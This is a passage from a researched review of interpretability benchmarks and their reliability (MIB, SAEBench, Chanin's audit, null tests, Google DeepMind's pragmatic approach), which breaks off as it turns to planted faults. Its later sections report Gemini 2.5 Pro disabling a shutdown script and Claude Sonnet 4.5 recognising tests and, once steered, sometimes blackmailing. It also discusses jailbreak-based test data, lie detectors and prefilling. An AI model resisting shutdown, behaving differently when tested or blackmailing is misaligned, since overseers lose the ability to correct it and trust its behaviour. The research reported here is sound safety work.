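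To locate causal variables, Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear steps to DAS, which let it combine activations in more complicated ways. In Llama, their simpler version raised the average score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. It did not improve the score for the carry, which was 53, compared with 54 for ordinary DAS.

Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods of this kind can find almost any concept, including ones the model doesn't use. The added network may compute the concept itself, in which case the swaps would work without showing where the model stores anything. A competitor could unknowingly move up the leaderboard this way. Running the same method on a model with random weights would be a useful check, because a high score there could not come from anything the model had learned.

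### Why so few teams took part

MIB had nearly everything the common task method requires, and the workshop added a deadline and published the teams' papers. But the turnout was smaller than it looks from the number of teams. Eight of the ensemble paper's nine authors also belonged to the causal-variable team. The edge-selection team included four of MIB's authors, two of whom helped organise the shared task. Only two groups had none of MIB's authors, and together they had 14 people, fewer than the 23 who built the benchmark.

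The Netflix Prize attracted many entrants, but it offered a large reward and a problem that a hobbyist could understand quickly. Entrants to MIB had to know how to patch activations and needed enough computing power to do it on several models. For the causal-variable track, they also had to upload a trained transformation of the activations, its inverse and the code to run them. The field is also small, and no company was waiting to use the winning method.

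One shared task can't show which of these obstacles mattered most. The number of entries also understates MIB's influence, since researchers can use its data and metrics in their own papers without submitting an entry. The leaderboard stayed open after the workshop. But the turnout is good evidence that a careful benchmark doesn't automatically attract many entrants, even with a workshop to support it. Similarly, members of the AxBench team produced some of the main methods that followed that benchmark.

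### Are the tasks too simple?

Practitioners don't need to know how GPT-2 works out who received an apple in a sentence, which is one of the behaviors MIB tests. The benchmark's tasks have short inputs and answers of a word, a letter or a number, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. A method that finds the circuit for such a task may fail on the long, open-ended answers that people want from language models. One attempt at harder material is the later AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which uses olympiad problems.

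The main defence of this control is that causal scoring depends on it. To measure what a component contributes, researchers need a second input that differs in one known respect, and they must know what the model should answer after the swap. Both requirements are easy to meet when every name is a single token and the sentences come from templates. They are much harder to meet when a model advises a patient, because changing one fact could reasonably change the whole answer and many answers would be acceptable.

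The science questions in MIB's most realistic task vary too much for Mueller and colleagues to change their content systematically, so the counterfactuals change only the order or the labels of the answer options. For example, the counterfactual for a question about how tigers get their stripes contains the same question. The components that recall the relevant biology may therefore behave nearly the same way on both inputs, and a circuit could leave them out without lowering its score much. The test mainly isolates how the model selects the letter of an answer, which makes it much closer to the simple multiple-choice task than its subject matter suggests.

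Mueller and colleagues defend localisation as a step in many other uses of interpretability, including safety work. That is a reasonable basis for a research benchmark, but MIB tests only that step. A developer choosing between two methods would also want to know whether the one with the lower CMD makes a fault easier to remove, and no MIB task measures this.

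## SAEBench and the audit of its scores

MIB's builders could work out in advance how a model should answer after each swap, so they could score methods against those answers. SAEs can't be scored this way because nobody has a list of the features that a language model really uses. Researchers therefore judge them by proxy metrics. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, March 2025) put eight of these metrics into one suite and became the standard way to compare SAE designs.

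### Sparsity against reconstruction

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes which features are active and how strongly. The decoder has a direction for each feature, and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activations. Training reduces

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ means fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Most papers that proposed a new SAE design measured mainly this trade-off. They counted the average number of active features per token, called L0, and tested how well the language model still predicted text when it ran on the rebuilt activations:

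loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

H is the model's prediction error, measured with the rebuilt activations, with the activations set to zero, and with the original activations. If these errors are 2.4, 10 and 2, the SAE recovers (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2) = 95% of the error added by setting the activations to zero. A design that recovered more at the same L0 counted as better.

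Karvonen and colleagues use an extreme case to show that sparsity and accurate reconstruction don't guarantee an interpretable SAE. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it.

A more realistic fault is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a feature for each concept has to activate both on a text about pigs. It can activate one fewer feature by learning "mammal except pig" instead of "mammal". This improves the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but anyone who uses the feature to find texts about mammals will miss those about pigs. The exceptions can also seem arbitrary. For example, a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason.

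### The eight metrics

| Group | Metric | What it tests | A practical task it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Whether a probe can recognise a labelled concept, such as a profession, from one to five features | Monitoring a model for a concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Whether the main feature for a first letter misses some words | Relying on a feature to catch every case |
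| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and predict from the description which texts activate it | Reading features to learn what a model represents |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well | Drawing conclusions about the original model |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether changing a city's country leaves its language alone | Editing one fact |
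| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether a model can lose dangerous biology knowledge and keep other subjects | Removing hazardous knowledge |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features cures a biased classifier | Repairing a classifier without retraining it |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms only that class's probe | Removing one concept cleanly |

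SCR comes closest to the hospital auditor's problem. Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can rely on gender. They then find the SAE features most associated with gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on people of both sexes in both jobs:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

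If the accuracy rises from 60% to 74% and an unbiased classifier gets 95%, the score is 14 / 35 = 0.40. TPP doesn't use a biased classifier. It is the drop in accuracy for the target class minus the average drop for the other classes. If removing the "dentist" features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 3, the score is 0.17.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and ran the suite on them. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, is trained so that the first part of the dictionary must rebuild the activations alone, then a larger part, then the whole dictionary. This pushes general concepts into the early features and leaves the details to later ones. At the usual levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka SAE was the best design on five of the eight metrics, although it was slightly worse than several others at reconstruction.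 It led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. When they enlarged the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, most other designs got worse at separating concepts, while the Matryoshka SAE generally improved.

These results come from Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think the small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. They also do not combine the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. This avoids the averaging problems that affected SuperGLUE.

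### How new designs argued their case

With SAEBench, researchers could argue for designs that did worse on the old trade-off, the main example being the Matryoshka SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the opposite case, the Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from the activations before choosing the next. It reconstructs activations very well, which would have looked like progress under the older measure, but it scores poorly on SAEBench.

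SAEBench scores also influenced which designs other researchers studied. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) concentrated on BatchTopK and JumpReLU because of the two designs' popularity and results on SAEBench. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature.

Most proposed improvements to SAEs are smaller than the move to Matryoshka SAEs. For example, a researcher changes the sparsity penalty and reports a slightly higher score, and others build on the higher-scoring version. This works only if the benchmark can detect small differences.

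### The audit of May 2026

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested whether it can. Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, examined six evaluations: sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes. The last, added to SAEBench after its publication, is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. He left out absorption, which diagnoses one fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

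He first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different seeds. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as which texts to sample. The SAE doesn't change between runs, so any difference between the scores is noise.

Suppose design A has a true TPP score of 0.100 when researchers remove 50 features, and design B has a true score of 0.090. In Chanin's reruns, this score had a standard deviation of 0.021. The difference between one run of A and one run of B then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.021 = 0.030, three times the true gap. If the noise follows a bell curve, B will score higher in about 37% of such comparisons. A researcher would have to average about 34 runs of each design to reduce the risk of a wrong ranking to 2.5%. On sae-probes with five features, the standard deviation was only 0.002, so single runs would almost always correctly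 rank two designs whose true scores differ by 0.010.

Chanin turns this into a rule for comparing single runs, where s is the standard deviation over the five reruns:

smallest reliable gap = 3.93 × s

The multiplier is large partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold, but by less than the audit states. The audit reports thresholds of about 1.6s for three runs of each SAE and 1.0s for five, but its own formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s.

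The next table adds two further tests to the rerun results. One follows the scores of four SAEs through training. The other compares how 35 SAEs rank by score with how they rank by known quality on artificial data. A value of +1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Evaluation | Rerun noise, as a share of the score | Smallest reliable gap | Score during training | Agreement with known quality |
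|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.2% | 0.008 | Rises | – |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 1.2% | 0.035 | Rises | +0.70 |
| RAVEL, average score | 0.2% | 0.004 | Rises | – |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 0.016 | Rises | – |
| SCR, 10 features | 4.4% | 0.031 | Falls for two of four SAEs | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features | 6.2% | 0.086 | Falls for all four | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 features | 39% | 0.04 | Rises for all four | −0.03 |
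| TPP, 500 features | 2.8% | 0.039 | Falls for all four | +0.60 |

TPP with 10 features had an average score of 0.025, so the smallest reliable gap is larger than the score. RAVEL's score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. Each part varied by more than 2% between runs but their average hardly changed, so the two evidently move in opposite directions.

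### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested 28 snapshots per SAE. SCR with 10 features fell as the BatchTopK SAEs trained, and TPP fell for all four SAEs when he removed 50 or more features. Taken literally, these scores would imply that training makes an SAE worse, which he considers clearly wrong.

That conclusion is probably right but not certain. Training improves reconstruction and sparsity, but absorption shows that a concept can become harder to isolate even as these improve, so a falling score could reflect real damage. A researcher who sees SCR fall cannot tell whether the cause is damage or a faulty metric.

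For a harder comparison, he trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many dictionary sizes they used at each training step. Practitioners face such choices, and Google DeepMind apparently used the same scheme for its newer SAE collection, Gemma Scope 2. He trained each variant three times from different seeds. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded training noise. Four of these were reconstruction measures, and the other three were sae-probes with one feature and with five, and the RAVEL average.

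On nine of the 34 scores, each training seed produced a different winner, but Chanin acknowledges that chance alone would produce this result on about 38% of scores. Comparing the metrics' rankings gives better evidence. The rankings agreed moderately on the four very different SAEs, with an average correlation of 0.44, and hardly at all on the four similar ones, where the average was 0.08.

The Matryoshka result is better supported after the audit than most claims researchers might make with SAEBench. Its 30–40% lead on SCR is well above the rerun noise, and the design also led on sparse probing and RAVEL, which passed the audit's tests. The suite mostly can't confirm small improvements to an existing design.

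### Testing the scores against known features

A stable score can still lack construct validity. To check this, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, which he got from SynthSAEBench. It contains no language model, only a program that generates artificial activations from features its builders chose:

activation = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ + constant

Each d is the direction of one feature and each c is its strength. On average, 34 of the 16,384 features are active at once, and the rest have a strength of zero. Each activation has only 768 numbers, so the features' directions have to overlap, as researchers believe they do in real models. About two thirds of the features form hierarchies in which, for example, "dog" can be active only when "animal" is.

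The 35 SAEs each had 4,096 features and covered five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Chanin measured their true quality mainly by pairing each SAE feature with a true feature and averaging how closely their directions matched. He then built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so he couldn't test either this way.

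Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on features that the SAEs should have learned. But with 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 99% on the simplest tasks, so the scores barely reflected differences in true quality, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 features did not correlate with true quality. Its correlation was higher, at 0.42, on features that the SAEs were too small to track, where a sound metric should show no correlation.

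Chanin's test of SCR included a perfect SAE made from the true features. With 10 features removed, SCR ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the perfect one. The overall correlation at that setting was still 0.65, similar to sparse probing's, so SCR is somewhat informative there. On three altered versions of the artificial data, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, but this variation is weak evidence because each figure comes from only five SAEs.

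### What the reliable scores miss

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR, TPP and the two separate parts of RAVEL. He recommends reporting reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, the RAVEL average and automated interpretability instead. To improve future metrics, he suggests more datasets, more reliable probes inside the tests, and a repeatable way of choosing features instead of random sampling.

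One of his own checks complicates this advice. He took a working SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that every feature wrote the wrong direction back into the model. This SAE would be useless for steering, yet it scored practically the same as before on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability, because these use only the encoder. Its SCR and TPP scores fell to around zero, and its RAVEL average dropped from 0.70 to 0.29.

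The steadiest metrics therefore don't measure half of the SAE, and he advises against two of the three that detected the damage. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour is left with the reconstruction measures and RAVEL, which in SAEBench covers only cities and Nobel laureates.

### Does the artificial model resemble a real one?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a minimum test. SAEs are built on the assumption that a language model's features are directions that add up. This is true by construction in SynthSAEBench, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. The same reasoning applies to metrics. If SCR ranks a perfect SAE below flawed ones when the true features are known, there is little reason to trust its rankings on a real model, where they are unknown. A metric that passes could still fail on a real model, because the model's features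 may not be simple directions.

They also argue that the artificial model reproduces patterns from real ones. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learn the best features on it despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs learn poor features despite good reconstruction. This evidence is partly circular, because both patterns are known from SAEBench scores, and the audit uses the artificial model to judge whether those scores are sound.

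Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on their own artificial data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and got a very different ranking. When some features were much more common than others, the Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while an older design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The features in their data were independent of each other, whereas most features in SynthSAEBench form hierarchies, which Matryoshka SAEs are built to capture. The SAEs' sizes also differed, so the hierarchies may not fully explain the different rankings. The choice of artificial data can evidently change which design wins, and nobody knows which data is closer to a language model.

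This weakness affects only the comparison with known quality. The findings on rerun noise and falling scores come from SAEs trained on real language models, mostly Gemma 2 2B.

The SAEBench paper contains a defence against some of the criticism of SCR, but little of the criticism of TPP. Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their rankings break down when they remove 500 features, more than a person could reasonably inspect, and SCR did worst in the audit at that setting. They based their main results on removing 20. With 20 features removed, SCR still agreed with known quality, but its score fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs, and TPP's rerun noise was 36%.

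### Null tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Some places matched by chance because the analysis had tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and needs the same kind of control. In a null test, researchers run the full analysis on a system that can't contain what they are looking for, usually the same network with random weights. This check would also help with MIB's most flexible methods. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. This was possible because the words in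 a review carry that information, and a random network preserves some of it.

Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, because the probability that the trained network outscores all 20 by luck is 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper stresses that many such controls take little compute, because shuffling the labels or rotating the activations requires no retraining. Controls for SAEs can take more, because a researcher who randomises the language model has to train a new SAE on it each time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each of their SAEs.

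Karvonen and colleagues ran a test of this kind in an appendix to SAEBench. They trained SAEs on a language model with random weights and compared them with SAEs from the trained version. The SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, only slightly better on automated interpretability, and worse on TPP. The researchers cautioned against comparing TPP between models, because probes on the random model start from lower accuracy.

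Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
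| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These "random" SAEs had learned more than the label suggests. One half could still train freely, and the limit on the decoder's movement was loose enough for a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with an initially unrelated feature. When Chanin randomised a whole SAE, its score fell from 0.86 to 0.74 on sparse probing and from 0.79 to 0.69 on automated interpretability. These scores therefore separate a trained SAE from a fully random one, but they are much less reliable for judging whether an SAE has learned the right features or only useful approximations to them.

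A null test also can't show which of two explanations is right if both pass it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem, because several incompatible accounts of a network can fit the same evidence equally well.

### Whether to use an SAE at all

SAEBench compares SAEs with each other, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler or supervised methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. On RAVEL, for example, a method trained directly on the task scored 0.87, compared with about 0.70 for the Gemma Scope SAEs in the audit. An SAE design could score highest on every metric in the suite and still be the wrong choice for steering, where AxBench had found SAEs weak, or for detecting harmful requests, which Google DeepMind tested them on.

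## Google DeepMind's move to practical test tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAE research and published Gemma Scope, the SAE collection that was the source of AxBench's concepts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team described testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting requests from users who intend harm.

The Google DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as telling whether a model is deceiving its developers, they should already be useful for something easier. The team wanted a task that other people cared about, that had a measurable result, and that seemed to suit SAEs. The task also had to make sense without reference to interpretability, so that the team could compare SAEs with whatever practitioners already used.

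### Detecting harmful requests

In the test, a classifier uses a language model's activations to predict whether the user's request is harmful. The correct label depends only on the user's intent, not on whether the model refuses. The harmful training examples came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets.

The researchers disguised some requests to make the task harder. They added jailbreaks to harmful requests. A jailbreak is text meant to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse, for instance by telling it to play a character. The researchers also made harmless requests that contained alarming text but asked only how many words it had.

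The training set had 4,046 examples. A separate test set had 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data. People who monitor real systems face a similar change because attackers keep inventing jailbreaks.

The baseline was a linear probe on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. It gives each activation a a weight w and adds up the results:

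score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + constant

The SAE probes instead used the strengths of 1 to 50 SAE features. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data because it could use everything in the activations. But it might also pick up accidental cues. In that case, an SAE probe limited to a few recognisable concepts, such as danger or violence, should work better on new jailbreaks.

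The linear probe did best on both kinds of data, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on new ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes using more features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but fell behind on the new data, where the team had expected them to do best.

The researchers suspected that the published SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary documents instead of conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

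The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored only 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. If these are differences in AUROC, like the other results, the new probe ranked a harmless request above a harmful one in about 5% of random pairs from the new data, compared with 0.1% for the original. This suggests that the problem lay in the SAE's reconstruction, which had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

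The experiment has two limits. The linear probe was so good that no method could have beaten it noticeably. The test could therefore show whether SAEs came close, but not whether they would help on a harder task. The linear probe also benefited from the SAEs. The researchers found that one of the SAE features that best separated the two training datasets responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison; otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them.

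### The decision about SAE research

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but did not think it alone justified a change of course. Other evidence was also discouraging, including AxBench's results on steering. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about a parallel study, reports that SAE probes didn't consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions. However, researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology, where the relevant clues may be spread throughout a prompt.

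The team stopped prioritising fundamental SAE research and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. It turned to other work, such as comparing models before and after training, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and unexplained behaviour. It also advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the faults that made SAEs fail at practical tasks.

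### Start from a goal and try the simple methods first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made testing on practical tasks its general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up its earlier ambition of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Its overall aim is to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, go well.

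A project should begin with what the team calls a North Star, a real goal that contributes to this aim. Such goals usually concern future models, which nobody can study yet, so researchers choose a proxy task that tracks progress towards the goal and can be measured on today's models. They check the choice by asking whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

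The team's earlier SAE work had gone badly by this standard. The researchers had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but they couldn't say how low the error had to be or what the improvement was useful for. They felt they had learned far more from tasks like detecting harmful intent.

Once the team has a task, it first tries the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Researchers should develop a new method only when the standard ones have failed.

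Projects can also start from curiosity. For these, the team recommends a setting that resembles future systems. It doesn't consider tiny models such as GPT-2 Small, one of the four models in MIB, good settings because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable models. The team also recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. Researchers should then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found, which can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. If they can't find one, they should normally move on.

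### A model that resisted shutdown

The team reached a result in one of its own projects without using any white-box tools. The goal was to be able to tell whether a model that seems misaligned is really acting on aims its developers don't want, or whether its behaviour has a harmless explanation.

For the proxy task, the team used a troubling behaviour in an existing Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, it received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

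This might have reflected a drive for self-preservation. White-box tools take a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the researchers first read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused. It couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritised the maths. If this explanation was right, a clearer instruction should end the resistance. The researchers told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, and it complied every time.

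The result is good evidence against a fixed drive for self-preservation in this setting, because a clearer instruction shouldn't remove such a drive. It is weaker evidence about other models. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The Google researchers could only guess why, because they had no access to those models' internals.

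### Noticing when a proxy has failed

The team accepts that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when it stops tracking the goal.

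In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Amer (2026) endorses the approach but thinks this advice is not detailed enough. Researchers can't replace a failed proxy unless they notice it has failed, and the team doesn't fully explain how to tell. Amer considers this the central open problem in the approach.

The team's leading example, from Anthropic, shows how difficult this work can be. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector for test awareness from one pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

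Stopping the model from mentioning that it is in a test may be a poor proxy task. Several steering vectors did this completely without leading to blackmail, one of the misbehaviours that appeared with other vectors. Those that didn't lead to blackmail may have left the model aware of the test but silent about it. Alternatively, the vectors that led to blackmail may have contained something that caused it. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt the second explanation but say that it needs checking. Scoring vectors by how often the model misbehaves would be a worse proxy, since the top score would go to whichever vector damaged the model's behaviour most.

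Changing the data can expose a bad proxy. The SAE probes for harmful intent, for example, looked nearly perfect until the team tried new jailbreaks. Bad proxies are harder to expose when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. A commenter on the December post gave the example of prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. Prefilling works on current models, but more capable ones may recognise it. The commenter suggested teaching a current model about prefilling and then testing whether it still works. This would check at least one kind of failure that researchers can already foresee.

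### Do metrics displace understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a May 2026 essay by Yogesh, argues that the approach combines the disadvantages of science and engineering. Yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for whether they improve a chosen metric. Researchers may intend to keep both, but he expects them to end up relying on the metric because it is easier to read. White-box tools also take more work than prompting. If they must still outperform prompting, he argues, the research that survives will be whatever did so, even if other work taught people more.

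His example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic presented that month. It uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions may include information that isn't in the activations, and that nobody can trace a statement back to the part of the activations that produced it. Yogesh concludes that the tool doesn't provide real understanding and may mislead people who use it to monitor a model.

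The second conclusion is less certain, because an imperfect tool can still be useful if people check its suggestions. Anthropic tested the tool on a practical task, and it helped automated auditors find the cause of a model's misbehaviour.

Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. If one direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and researchers can check whether it does. According to Google DeepMind, a project that contributes an explanation mainly needs to make nontrivial predictions that turn out to be true, and doesn't always have to beat rival methods. Yogesh's argument applies most strongly to researchers who insist on white-box tools when an easier method would do. The team on the shutdown project avoided the extra work of using such tools by reading the chain of thought.

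### Discoveries without a plan

Another commenter on the December post objected to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and the theory of evolution would change the world, especially before developing them. The commenter added that a researcher who considers only projects that should have an impact within ten years may never begin the most important work. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) also responded with an example from history. Bau told a workshop on mechanistic interpretability that the field's present situation reminded him of the 17th-century transformation of glassmaking in Murano, near Venice.

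Famous discoveries are a biased sample, because people remember Newton and forget the curious researchers who found nothing. But the team's own examples partly support the objection. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. Lindsey's colleagues spent a month or two on another project, about what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, before they had a clear goal. The Google researchers accept that this project might have gone nowhere if Lindsey's colleagues had insisted on a proxy task from the start. They attribute the group's success partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

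The remaining disagreement is about how much of each kind of research the field should do. The Google team wants some curiosity-driven science to continue, but thinks researchers do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team also admits that it is hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. Whether that is too few depends on how often each kind of research produces useful results, and nobody has good figures for that.

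### The case for foundations first

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that explainability researchers develop methods too early, before defining what an explanation is for and how to tell a good one from a bad one. Their criticism applies to methods that promise to help users, not to research on model internals for scientific understanding.

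To support this, the researchers had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its answers indicated that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. An error rate of around 12% could change the two 11% figures a lot, but most of the papers clearly proposed methods.

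They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. About three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. More than half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only 29% because rigorous research supported it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that more trial and error in explainability may only add to the confusion, because the field has no clear signal of progress. They are answering the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. Deep learning researchers did have a clear signal, they argue, because their models' predictions improved on shared benchmarks.

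The harmful-intent experiment gave the team a clear signal about which classifier to use without any theory of explanation, but the researchers couldn't say why the SAEs had performed worse. "Harmful intent" might be a vague label that doesn't correspond to a few simple concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE could fail. That would suggest a basic problem with using SAEs for such tasks. Or it might be a simple combination of concepts that these SAEs had learned badly, which would be a reason to build better ones. A more precise definition of the target would have made these two explanations easier to tell apart.

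In practice, the two positions are closer than they sound. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow research to start from an application, and they want researchers to choose metrics for a particular task. Unlike the Google team, they would accept an automatic metric as a proxy only after a study has shown that it predicts how well people do the task with the explanations. Repeating that study from time to time would partly answer Amer's question about how to notice that a proxy has failed.

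### Private tasks and public benchmarks

Google DeepMind's researchers warn against treating a proxy task as a benchmark to optimise. One project they supervised instead used such a task to test a finding. Two researchers found SAE features that seemed to indicate whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent facts where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. This was convincing partly because they had searched for the features without considering whether the model answered.

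The same task would make a poor public benchmark. Many steering vectors unrelated to a model's knowledge can change how often it says "I don't know", and competitors would have an incentive to submit them. The two researchers had no such incentive, because they wanted to know whether their explanation was right.

A team can also drop a private task as soon as it stops being informative. A public benchmark is much harder to drop because researchers have published papers and built reputations on its scores. Developers were still quoting SWE-bench Verified scores long after its tasks had begun to leak.

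But with a private task, the same team chooses the task, runs the baselines and decides what counts as success, without an independent check. In exploratory projects, it may choose the task after seeing the results. Outsiders also can't easily test a better method on the same task. Smith and colleagues hoped that even if current SAEs failed at their task, it could measure the progress of later ones, as had happened with an unlearning test that SAEBench adopted. But other laboratories can't repeat the harmful-intent test exactly, because some of its test data came from an internal Google collection of chats.

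## Finding planted faults, from image classifiers to AuditBench

Google DeepMind's researchers knew what they wanted to detect when they tested SAEs on harmful requests, but an auditor often has to find a fault without a description of it. A new model may, for example, flatter its users, favour one country or cheat on programming tasks.

Researchers can turn this problem into a benchmark by planting a fault in a model, as in the X-ray example, and giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is. The planted fault is the ground truth, like the known circuit in the InterpBench-style model that MIB used. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

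### Triggers in an image classifier

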